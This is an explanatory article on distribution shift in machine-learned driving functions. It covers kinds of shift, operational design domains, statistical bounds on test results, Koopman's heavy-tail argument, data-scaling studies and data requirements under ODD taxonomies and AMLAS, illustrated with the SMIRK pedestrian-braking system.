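# Distribution shift and the verification of machine-learned driving

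## Machine-learned driving functions, their data and the kinds of distribution shift

A machine-learned driving function is vehicle software whose behaviour comes from recorded examples instead of a programmer's rules. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, engineers collect street images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and a training procedure adjusts the millions of numbers inside a neural network until its output agrees with the marks. The engineers then test the network on images they held back. Distribution shift is the difference between the probability distribution of this development data and that of the data the function receives in use. It arises, for instance, when a detector developed and tested on images of dry summer streets runs on a wet November evening, a condition its test score does not cover.

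The importance of the detector depends on the system around it. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. At Level 2 of the industry scale, a driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully engaged. An automated driving system (ADS), at Levels 3 to 5, aims to perform the whole driving task without driver involvement, within defined conditions. If the detector misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still brake in a Level 2 car, but in an ADS other software has to compensate for the error. According to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the first global regulation for such systems requires them to drive at least as well as a competent human.

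### How driving networks learn

Engineers have traditionally divided the driving task into stages. Perception identifies objects, lanes and signs from camera images, laser-scanner (lidar) returns and radar echoes. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering and braking. Neural networks can perform perception, prediction and planning, and they learn from different signals.

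Perception networks usually learn from labelled pairs of an input x, such as an image, and the right answer y, such as the position of every pedestrian in that image. A loss function measures the gap between the network's output and y, and training changes the network's parameters step by step to reduce the average loss over the examples. Human annotators label accurately but cannot keep up with the volume of data, as Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, while automatic labelling can keep up but introduces noise and misalignment.

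Prediction does not require annotators to label where a car went, because the recording shows this a few seconds later. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a study of shift detection in prediction networks, uses ten-second scenes, with the first five seconds of motion as the input and the next five as the target.

Planning networks learn mostly by imitating human drivers, according to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In behaviour cloning, the network receives what a human driver's car recorded and learns to output what the driver did. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, usually in a simulator, and is rewarded or penalised for the result. Guan, Liu and colleagues see reinforcement learning as most useful for interacting with traffic and recovering from the network's own errors.

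An end-to-end network joins the stages. In the narrow sense, it maps pixels directly to steering commands. Guan and colleagues use the term for any system whose learned parts serve the final driving plan, and many such systems keep recognisable intermediate stages. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has built one of these. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes encoders for the sensor data and a decoder that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories. Training signals pass through the whole model, but it also outputs explicit objects and road elements. A large "teacher" version trains a smaller one that can run in the car, and a separate layer checks the trajectories the smaller model proposes.

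A Waymo vice president said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo competes with those companies, so the remark carries limited weight on its own. But the choice of system does affect verification, because an engineer can check an explicit object list against labels, and a network that outputs only steering angles provides no such list.

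### Training, validation and test sets

Developers split their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the network's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose, for example, the architecture, when to stop training and where to set a detection threshold. Each choice adapts the network a little to the validation data, so they need a test set, untouched until the end, to estimate performance on new inputs. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that repeated scoring against even a hidden test set leaks information to the developers, which makes its estimates less reliable.

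The estimate depends on the assumption that every example in all the sets, and every input on the road, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption.

Driving data almost inherently violate the independence assumption. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same image, and if one lands in the training set and the other in the test set, the network can score well through memorization. Abrecht and colleagues cite the street-image dataset Cityscapes, in which each city is assigned to a single split to prevent this, though frames from the same city remain related.

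Developers deliberately break the "identically distributed" part by collecting extra near-collisions, because a random sample of driving contains very few. Xu and colleagues propose to score each scenario by a weighted sum of its risk, the model's uncertainty about it and its distance from the existing training data, and to focus effort on the scenarios with high scores. This may well produce a better driver, but the frequencies in the resulting dataset no longer match those of any road. The development data come from the training distribution, P, and what the vehicle meets on the road comes from the operating distribution, Q. Because of this selective collection, P and Q differ before anything in the world has changed.

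### Kinds of shift

P and Q are both distributions over pairs of input and right answer, and any such joint distribution splits in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input. p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and p(x | y) is the probability of each input given the answer. Covariate, label and concept shift each change one factor in a pair and leave the other fixed, but semantic novelty doesn't fit this scheme.

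| Kind | What changes from P to Q | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x): the frequency or appearance of inputs | The right answer for a given input | Fog greys the images, and a pedestrian in them is still a pedestrian |
| Label shift | p(y): the frequency of each answer | What each kind of object looks like | Cyclists are six times as common as in the training city |
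| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | p(x) | A new law bans turning right on red, and the junctions look as before |
| Semantic novelty | The set of possible answers | Nothing in particular | Electric scooters appear, and the network has no class for them |

Covariate shift can cause errors even though the correct output for each input stays the same. Training yields only an approximation of p(y | x), and the training examples constrain that approximation only near the inputs they contain.

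Label shift causes errors in a less obvious way, because the frequency of each class changes but its appearance does not. Suppose a distant, half-hidden figure produces a certain blur with probability 0.3 if it is a cyclist and 0.1 if it is a pedestrian. Where cyclists make up 5% of such figures, the blur indicates a cyclist with probability (0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 0.14. Where they make up 30%, the same calculation gives 0.56, so the best label for identical pixels changes from pedestrian to cyclist.

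The natural factorisation depends on the task. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) recommends p(y) p(x | y) for inferring causes from effects and p(x) p(y | x) for inferring effects from causes. Label shift is a natural concern in perception, which infers a cause, such as a pedestrian, from the pixels it produces. Planners are more exposed to concept shift because the traffic scene causes the manoeuvre. The kind of shift also depends on the inputs. If the planner's input includes a map of where turning on red is lawful, a change in the law changes x, and the planner may already have learned the right response.

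Sources use different names for these shifts. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, use "target shift" for what the table lists as label shift, and Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of a new class as label shift. Semantic novelty is worth separating because a network with a fixed list of classes cannot output a class that is not on the list, however well it has learned. Ullrich and colleagues add that in practice recognising a shift matters more than determining its type. That is reasonable for software in a moving car, which must react either way, but less so for the engineer who has to repair the function. After a covariate shift, the engineer can keep the old labels and add new data, but after a concept shift, training on the old labels would produce wrong answers.

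### Where shift comes from

A change of place usually brings several kinds of shift together. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK, where the other vehicles, weather and road layouts are different. Traffic law and unwritten conventions also change at the border. Ullrich and colleagues list pedestrian priority, tolerance of violations and honking norms as examples of such conventions. Seasons change the light, weather and people's clothing even on streets the vehicle has already driven.

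The vehicle itself can also cause distribution shift. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on workshops with the Swedish automotive industry, where car and truck makers asked how far images from a car's camera could be used for a truck, whose camera sits higher. Sensor mountings also loosen and vibrate, and sensors age. According to *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers have studied changes in how a vehicle responds to its controls far less than changes in weather, light and sensors.

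Road works make the street differ from the stored map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the onboard computer must work out sudden detours and temporary stop signs for itself. Differences in other drivers' habits mainly affect prediction. *Forecasting the Past* tests these separately from weather, city and time of day by removing certain manoeuvres from the training data and including them only in the test data.

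Software changes are easy to overlook because the road stays the same. Hodge and colleagues describe a module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. A routine update can also cause a shift. If a new detector draws slightly tighter boxes around cars, every input to the prediction network behind it changes. A learned planner can even create its own shift. Guan and colleagues describe how a small deviation from the human expert's driving puts the car in a position that is rare in the demonstrations, where the next error is more likely and larger, until the car leaves its route or hits something.

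### The operational design domain

Developers limit the range of Q by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the system to work. The draft UN regulation asked manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

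An ODD states in words which conditions are allowed, but not how often each occurs. "Urban roads up to 50 km/h, rain permitted" covers both a dry spring and a wet autumn, although Q differs between them. The ODD also does not match what the network has learned, as Hodge and colleagues illustrate with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training images contain too few examples. A third sign may be present in the data and still go unlearned, because the training settings were chosen for the best overall score at the expense of that sign. A check that the vehicle is within its ODD would flag only the Chinese sign.

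### Conventional verification and the missing requirement

Conventional software verification starts from a written requirement, such as "When the driver presses the brake pedal, cruise control shall disengage within 100 milliseconds." A programmer writes code to meet the requirement, a reviewer reads the code, a tester checks the response to the pedal, and a trace record links the requirement, code and test. If the test fails, engineers can use the record to find the lines at fault. Coverage measurements show which lines no test has run. ISO 26262, the automotive functional-safety standard, builds on this practice. Borg and colleagues found in 2018 that the standard's code reviews and coverage measures were not useful for a network with hundreds of millions of parameters.

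The deeper difficulty is that nobody can write a specification of which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian. Abrecht and colleagues note that this is the reason for using a network, which does not need one. The training examples take the place of the specification, and Hodge and colleagues describe the training data as, in effect, an encoding of the requirements. A gap in the data is then a gap in the requirements, and no reviewer will find it by reading. Two networks can also reach the same test score and fail on different inputs, because the examples do not determine how a network behaves on inputs that fall between them.

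Some written requirements can still be applied to machine-learned driving. Waymo's checking layer tests each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, which people can state in advance. Waymo says explicit objects make this validation possible, but a learned encoder produces those objects, and a rule about keeping clear of pedestrians protects only the pedestrians the system has detected. A requirement for the detector has to be statistical, such as missing no more than one in 10,000 pedestrians within 40 metres. A miss rate is defined only for a particular distribution of pedestrians, streets and weather, so a network that meets the requirement on one distribution may not meet it on another.

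### The zero-failure bound

If a test of a statistical requirement produces no failures in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This assumes that each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability f. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − f)ⁿ. Values of f that make this chance less than 5% are hard to reconcile with the test result, so the upper bound on f is the solution of (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, that solution is f ≈ 3/n.

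*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects they did not observe in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and notes that the risk may not be zero even when no events were seen. In driving, a single trial may be a mile, a trip or a scenario, as in the studies that *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) collects.

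A detector that finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 test encounters has a miss rate below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing that it meets the requirement of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a miss.

Suppose the 3,000 trials were video frames, 50 from each of 60 encounters. Frames of the same person in the same light tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of independent trials is closer to 60 and the bound closer to 3/60, or 5%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that even a small doubt about independence eventually undermines the confidence gained from failure-free tests. Strongly related tests would also produce a long run of successes, so more testing does not remove the doubt.

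The bound also applies only to the distribution the trials were drawn from. If all 3,000 encounters took place in summer daylight, the figure of one in 1,000 holds only for summer daylight. The miss rate on a wet November evening could be one in 20 without contradicting the test results.

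## Why a good test result does not carry over to the road

A test score is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs in the test data. The failure rate on the road is also an average over situations, but weighted by how often each one occurs on the road. If the test covered every situation the vehicle will meet, an engineer could correct for this difference by reweighting the results. This correction cannot account for situations absent from the test, because there are no results for them.

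### Reweighting the test result

Write ℓ(x) for the expected loss on input x, such as the probability that a detector misses the pedestrian in that image. Testing estimates the sum of p(x) ℓ(x) over all inputs, while the operating risk uses q(x) in place of p(x). Multiplying and dividing by p(x) connects the two:

operating risk = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · ℓ(x)

Statisticians call the ratio q(x)/p(x) an importance weight. If an input is ten times as common on the road as in the test, its test result counts ten times. The formula assumes covariate shift, so that ℓ(x) is the same on the road as in the test. If the right answers change as well, the weights have to be calculated for pairs of input and answer, as in the version that Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*.

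Suppose a system fails once per million miles in ordinary conditions and once per thousand miles in a rare condition, such as low sun on a wet road. The rare condition makes up 0.1% of test miles and 1% of operating miles.

Test rate: 0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per mile

Operating rate: 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per mile

The overall failure rate is five and a half times as high on the road, although the system performs as it did in the test under each condition. An engineer who knows the two shares can give failures in the rare condition a weight of 10 and calculate the failure rate on the road from the test log.

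However, that estimate depends heavily on chance. A test of one million miles includes only 1,000 miles in the rare condition, where the engineer should expect a single failure. There is about a 37% chance of seeing no failures there, in which case the reweighted estimate is near 10⁻⁶. With two failures, it is near 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. *Stratified Learning* (2021), a study of covariate shift, cites earlier findings that weighting can reduce bias while greatly increasing variance.

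The example is also easier than real driving because someone has already identified the rare condition and counted its miles. Nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for a camera image. Engineers usually estimate the ratio between them directly, for example by training a classifier to tell test inputs from road inputs and converting its probabilities into weights. *Mandoline* (2021), which applies importance weighting to model evaluation, identifies high-dimensional data as one of the main obstacles to estimating this ratio.

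If the test includes no miles in the rare condition, the condition's weight is 1% divided by zero. The sum covers only inputs the test contains, so it omits the condition and gives 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, which is slightly better than the raw test score and about one eleventh of the true risk. Fang and colleagues prove that the reweighted risk is always lower than the true risk when the operating distribution includes inputs that the training distribution cannot produce. They correct for this by separating out the operating examples that fall outside the training data and adding the loss on those examples directly. This works, but it requires labelled examples from the operating distribution, which a developer may not have before release.

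### The Ben-David bound

Unlabelled recordings are easier to get. A company can drive a sensor car through a new city for a month before anyone marks a single pedestrian. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how far such recordings can limit the error in the new place. For a classifier that chooses between two answers, and leaving out a term for finite samples, their result is:

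error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The divergence d compares the inputs. It is based on how often two classifiers of the kind the developer could have trained disagree with each other on P and on Q. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any such pair. If the pair with the largest difference disagrees on 2% of images in the old city and 12% in the new one, half the divergence is 10 percentage points. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two places apart and take its success as a sign of high divergence.

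The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that any single classifier of that kind could achieve. The proof compares the trained classifier with the one that achieves this minimum, the joint classifier. On Q, the trained classifier's error is at most the joint classifier's error plus the disagreement between the two. That disagreement exceeds their disagreement on P by at most half the divergence, and their disagreement on P is at most the sum of the two classifiers' errors on P. The trained classifier's error on Q is therefore at most its error on P, plus half the divergence, plus the joint classifier's errors on P and Q, which add up to λ.

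Computing λ requires measuring the error on Q, which takes right answers that unlabelled recordings don't contain. Suppose a new law reverses the right answer on 5% of a planner's inputs but doesn't change how the streets look. The divergence is zero because the inputs are distributed as before. But any classifier is wrong on each of the affected inputs either before or after the change, so λ is at least 5%. If the test error is 1%, an engineer who assumed λ was negligible would promise a 1% error on the road, while a planner that kept following the old rule could be wrong on up to 6% of inputs.

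Later theory has not removed this obstacle. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that such bounds, in their general form, contain a term that cannot be estimated. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more broadly that even with complete knowledge of P and the inputs under Q, nobody can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on Q without assuming something about the shift. A method that is correct for covariate shift can be wrong for label shift, and one cannot always tell from the unlabelled data which has occurred. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, also depends on such assumptions.

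The bound is also too loose to certify a driving function. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found all of them vacuous, meaning that they excluded no realistic error rate. The researchers tightened the bounds considerably with newer techniques. But if a detector may miss only one pedestrian in 10,000, a divergence term of even one percentage point makes the bound too loose to certify it. The bound is more useful as a list of conditions that must hold for a test result to transfer. The condition an engineer has to argue for without measurement is that a single rule fits both places.

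### Missing mass

How much of the road did the test leave out? Statisticians call the total probability of all the types absent from a sample its missing mass. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on estimating it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate is very simple:

missing mass ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

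Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 independent encounters with objects lying in the road, and analysts sort them into types such as tyre, mattress or ladder. If 120 types appear exactly once, the next object has an estimated 1.2% chance (120/10,000) of being a type that is not in the log. Analysts can check this reasoning by removing each encounter in turn and looking for its type among the other 9,999. The type is missing exactly when it occurred only once in the full log, which is true for 120 of the 10,000 encounters.

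A detector can have a perfect record on every object type in the test log and still fail too often on the road. With a missing mass of 1.2%, 1.2% of encounters involve types absent from the log. If the detector fails on one in 100 of those objects, they alone cause 1.2 failures per 10,000 encounters, which exceeds a limit of one in 10,000.

The estimate depends heavily on how analysts define a type. If they label everything "debris", no type appears only once and the estimated missing mass is zero. If they record colour, angle and lighting, nearly every object is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Counting video frames as separate observations also distorts the estimate, because a single mattress filmed in 50 frames no longer looks rare. Like the zero-failure bound, the estimate holds only for the distribution behind the data, so an estimate from a Phoenix log does not apply to Boston.

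One sighting of a ladder may not be enough to train or test a detector on ladders. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the calculation to types with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. The result is the share of operation for which there is too little data, which engineers can use in planning.

### Koopman's heavy tail

More testing reduces the missing mass, but how fast depends on how the probability is spread over rare types. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), by Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and drives a billion test miles, and engineers repair every problem they find. The worlds differ only in the number of kinds of surprise. The table adds the Good–Turing estimate to Koopman's figures.

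| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds found in testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Share of future surprises that are of an unseen kind (Good–Turing) | About 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | No surprises left, if every repair works | 1.01 million |

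The "many kinds" world has a heavy tail, meaning that each rare event adds negligible risk alone, but together they make up most of the risk. In that world, a billion miles and about a thousand repairs improve the vehicle by 1%. Both worlds produce the same number of failures during the test, but the same problem recurs less often in the "many kinds" world. A team whose failure log contains almost no problem twice therefore has reason to think it is working in that world.

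In 2018 Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", and the figures are illustrative, but there is a plausible reason to expect such a tail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that a surprise need not involve a strange object, because ordinary things can combine in new ways. Twenty yes-or-no features of a street scene allow more than a million combinations.

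The example also assumes that each repair fixes exactly one kind of surprise. A network that learned something general from a repair would do better than the table suggests. It could also do worse, because retraining sometimes fails. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

ISO 21448, the automotive standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), sorts scenarios into known and unknown, safe and unsafe, and sets out a process for shrinking the unknown unsafe group (*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021). *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if these scenarios have a heavy-tailed distribution, it may cost too much to find enough of them before release, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety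 for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise the terminology of safety standards more generally for emphasising hazards that someone has identified, even though a driverless car operates in an open world.

### No oracle for new inputs

In conventional software, the written requirement serves as the oracle, the tester's source of right answers, even for inputs that nobody has tried. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses the sine function to compare coded and learned software. A tester can check either a coded program or a network that learned sine from examples by picking any number, computing its sine from the definition and comparing the output. There is no such definition of a pedestrian, and the paper lists this lack of formal properties among the main challenges of verifying learned software.

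People check a pedestrian detector's output by looking at images, and they can judge only images that someone has recorded and selected. An image with a missed pedestrian is unlikely to be selected, because the detector's output is the same as it would be for an empty road. The failure goes uncounted unless another sensor detects the pedestrian or the car nearly hits someone.

Human judges can also be unsure or lack a rule. Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then continue. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". An annotator told to mark stop signs would mark both the same way. Until someone decides how to label a stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt, there is no right answer against which to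 score the network.

For planning, developers often use the recorded human driver as a substitute oracle. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo counted a simulated drive as a failure if the planner caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human had. Only the progress rule depends on the human driver, and it would fail a planner that sensibly waited longer than the driver did.

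### Human drivers also meet novelty

People pass a driving test on a short sample of roads and then drive for decades in conditions the test didn't cover. This is a fair objection to demanding that a system be tested on everything. It shows that meeting new conditions does not by itself disqualify a driver, and that it is reasonable to judge a system by how well it drives compared with people.

A network's test score may not carry over to the road as a person's does. An examiner can rely on what people have learned outside driving. Koopman attributes human success with new situations partly to an understanding of the world that goes beyond past experience, and partly to noticing that something feels wrong and slowing down to gain time. Machine learning tends to be overconfident in such situations. Robotaxi companies compensate with remote assistants, but the car has to detect that it needs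 help, and an assistant may take tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene.

Comparing averages can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen list several criteria for acceptable safety, including a better overall record than human drivers and no transfer of risk to vulnerable groups. A fleet that crashed less often than human drivers but hit more pedestrians would meet the first of these criteria but not the second.

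### More data and larger models

Developers can also answer that the unseen part shrinks as datasets and networks grow. Recent experiments support this. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a simple camera-based planner on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from the real one. The error kept falling as they added data, but ever more slowly. They estimated from a fitted curve that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. Even these figures may be low, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

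A larger network helped more. With an image encoder of 24.3 million parameters, about 3,000 hours gave the accuracy that had taken 8,192 hours with one of 11.2 million. But the test routes had a deliberately similar mix of road types, light and weather to the training routes, although they were in different places, so the experiment gives little evidence of performance when that mix changes.

When the same planners had to steer in a simulator, the distance they covered before leaving the drivable area stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at around one kilometre. The scenarios were two motorways with little traffic. Naumann and colleagues partly blame the shift that a planner's own errors create. Baniodeh and colleagues found no such plateau at Waymo. With 447,000 hours of driving, simulated failures kept falling as they increased the computation spent on training. Their planner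 received tracked objects and maps instead of images, so it did not have to cope with the change from real to simulated pictures. (NVIDIA's researchers altered their training images to reduce that difference, without improving the result.)

Even at Waymo, the curve for the training objective flattens towards a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues could not determine whether the floor comes from the unpredictability of traffic or from limits in their data and inputs. Anyone who waits for more data to remove the remaining error is assuming that the second explanation is correct.

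A falling average error can also hide weaknesses in the situations that matter most. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained planners on increasing numbers of scenes and checked whether their internal signals predicted where other vehicles would go. A planner trained by imitation improved up to roughly 20,000 scenes and then levelled off. With more data, the planners learned to ignore distant vehicles, but in simulated near-collisions the signal for the dangerous vehicle still appeared too late. The planners also performed worse when other vehicles were removed from a scene, which ought to make driving easier. They had apparently learned to use surrounding traffic as a cue in ways that worked in typical scenes.

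The choice of data matters at least as much as the amount. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each category of driving data improved a planner's score and added data from the most useful categories. Their method outperformed other selection methods with up to 80% less data. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which turns ordinary single-camera videos into multi-camera training data, found that the more closely outside data resembled rare events, the more it helped with them.

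*CriticalScenes* (2026) trained planners on generated dangerous scenarios and tested them in a different simulated environment. The planner SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of runs in its original form and in 57.0% with a larger set of candidate trajectories. Training the larger version on the generated scenarios reduced the rate to 28.2%. Another planner, UniAD, made a large gain when scored against recorded driving, but its collision rate in the simulated environment fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

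Targeted data can therefore reduce the failure rate in a known condition. In the earlier example, training that cut failures in the rare condition from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per mile would lower the operating rate from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. But engineers would first need to know that the condition exists and that the system is weak there, and a heavy tail makes that difficult.

### A narrow operational design domain

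A developer can also reduce the problem by restricting where and when the vehicle drives. This is the strongest reply, because it changes the deployment distribution Q. A service that does not run in snow has no failures in snow to estimate, and the same number of test miles covers the remaining conditions more densely.

The restriction depends on the vehicle recognising the excluded condition in time. If the ODD in the earlier example excluded the rare condition and the vehicle always recognised it in time, the failure rate would be 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. If the vehicle recognised it only nine times out of ten, about 0.1% of its miles would still fall in that condition, and the failure rate would double to about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. Low sun on a wet road is also harder to exclude than snow, because it can begin as the vehicle rounds a bend.

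Even a small area contains unfamiliar events. Koopman's examples from ordinary streets include Halloween, foot races and students running across heavy traffic from a bus just before class, all of which can occur on a mapped road in permitted weather. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles have had trouble even with school buses, which are common, amid a series of incidents as robotaxi companies expand into new markets. Expansion further weakens the argument for relying on a narrow ODD, because the developer has to produce new evidence whenever it widens the ODD.

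## Specifying the operating conditions and the data they require

Assessing a driving function starts with a written description of where it will drive, from which engineers derive what the training and test data must contain. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, calculated that without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 no longer apply, even if engineers can interpret the software. Although nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, engineers can state on which roads, in what weather and at what speeds a detector has to find one.

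### ODD taxonomies

An ODD taxonomy is a hierarchical checklist of driving conditions. The British standards body BSI published one as PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). PAS 1883 informed the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into *Operational design domain* (2025), a guide to applying the ISO standard.

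The taxonomy has three main branches. Scenery covers whatever does not move, such as school zones, road types, lanes, signs, junctions and temporary structures. The headings in a draft of the standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), include rainfall, snowfall, wind, airborne particles, light and connectivity under environmental conditions. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

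Each attribute needs a range. Engineers can check "rainfall up to 5 mm/h" against a weather record, whereas "light rain" means different things to different engineers. Limits can also depend on each other. In BSI's example, a system may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. Under the 2020 document, a developer who names only a general category must comply with everything in it, so one who writes only "junctions" has also claimed roundabouts.

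ISO 34503 separates the ODD from the target operational domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that the ODD describes the conditions in which the vehicle can operate, and the target domain those in which it is meant to operate. If the target domain includes a tunnel and the ODD does not, the developer has to extend the system or change the route. Engineers also need traffic counts and weather records to estimate the operating distribution Q.

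The standard does not cover test procedures or the monitoring of ODD attributes during driving. A tree of categories is also a limited way to describe a street, since it can list "pedestrian" and "bicycle" under road users without anyone considering a pedestrian who pushes a bicycle. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that ODDs are complex enough to need more general structures, and points to the growing use of ontologies, which can also record how things relate to each other.

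### Covering the combinations

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes, and engineers divide each into five values, such as five bands of rainfall. This gives 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. At one simulated test per minute, running them all in sequence would take almost 19 years.

Pairwise testing is a common shortcut that requires every value of each attribute to occur at least once with every value of every other attribute. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and a few dozen are enough.

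This works well for faults that one or two conditions trigger, but many perception failures may need three conditions together, such as low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in dark clothes. The ten attributes have 15,000 three-way combinations. A suite of 40 tests contains at most 4,800 of them, so it omits more than two thirds.

A single passed test is also weak evidence about the failure rate in its cell. By the zero-failure calculation, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Conventional software usually treats all values in a well-chosen range alike, so one test can represent the range. But two images from the same cell can differ in millions of pixels, and a network may fail on only one of them. Pairwise coverage also doesn't account for how often each combination occurs, and it includes only the attributes and values that someone has listed.

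### Data requirements in AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for an ML component. It has six stages, which produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. In the third stage, engineers turn the safety requirements into requirements that the data be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.

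In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues carried out the whole process for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. They published the code, data and safety case, so SMIRK is unusually easy to check.

| Property | What engineers check | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Each sample belongs to the ODD and resembles the vehicle's own sensor data | The camera position matches the one on the car |
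| Completeness | The samples span the ODD's ranges | Crossing pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Balance | Each class and group has enough samples | Gender and age groups have fair representation |
| Accuracy | The labels are right | Each box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension |

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately minimal. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even so, the specification contains 20 data requirements, and a matrix links them to the safety requirements they support.

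To meet the data requirements, Borg and colleagues scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated people, varying the speed, direction and starting position. They added 100 scenarios with shapes such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake. The scripts kept the car stationary during recording, although the finished system has to work in a moving car.

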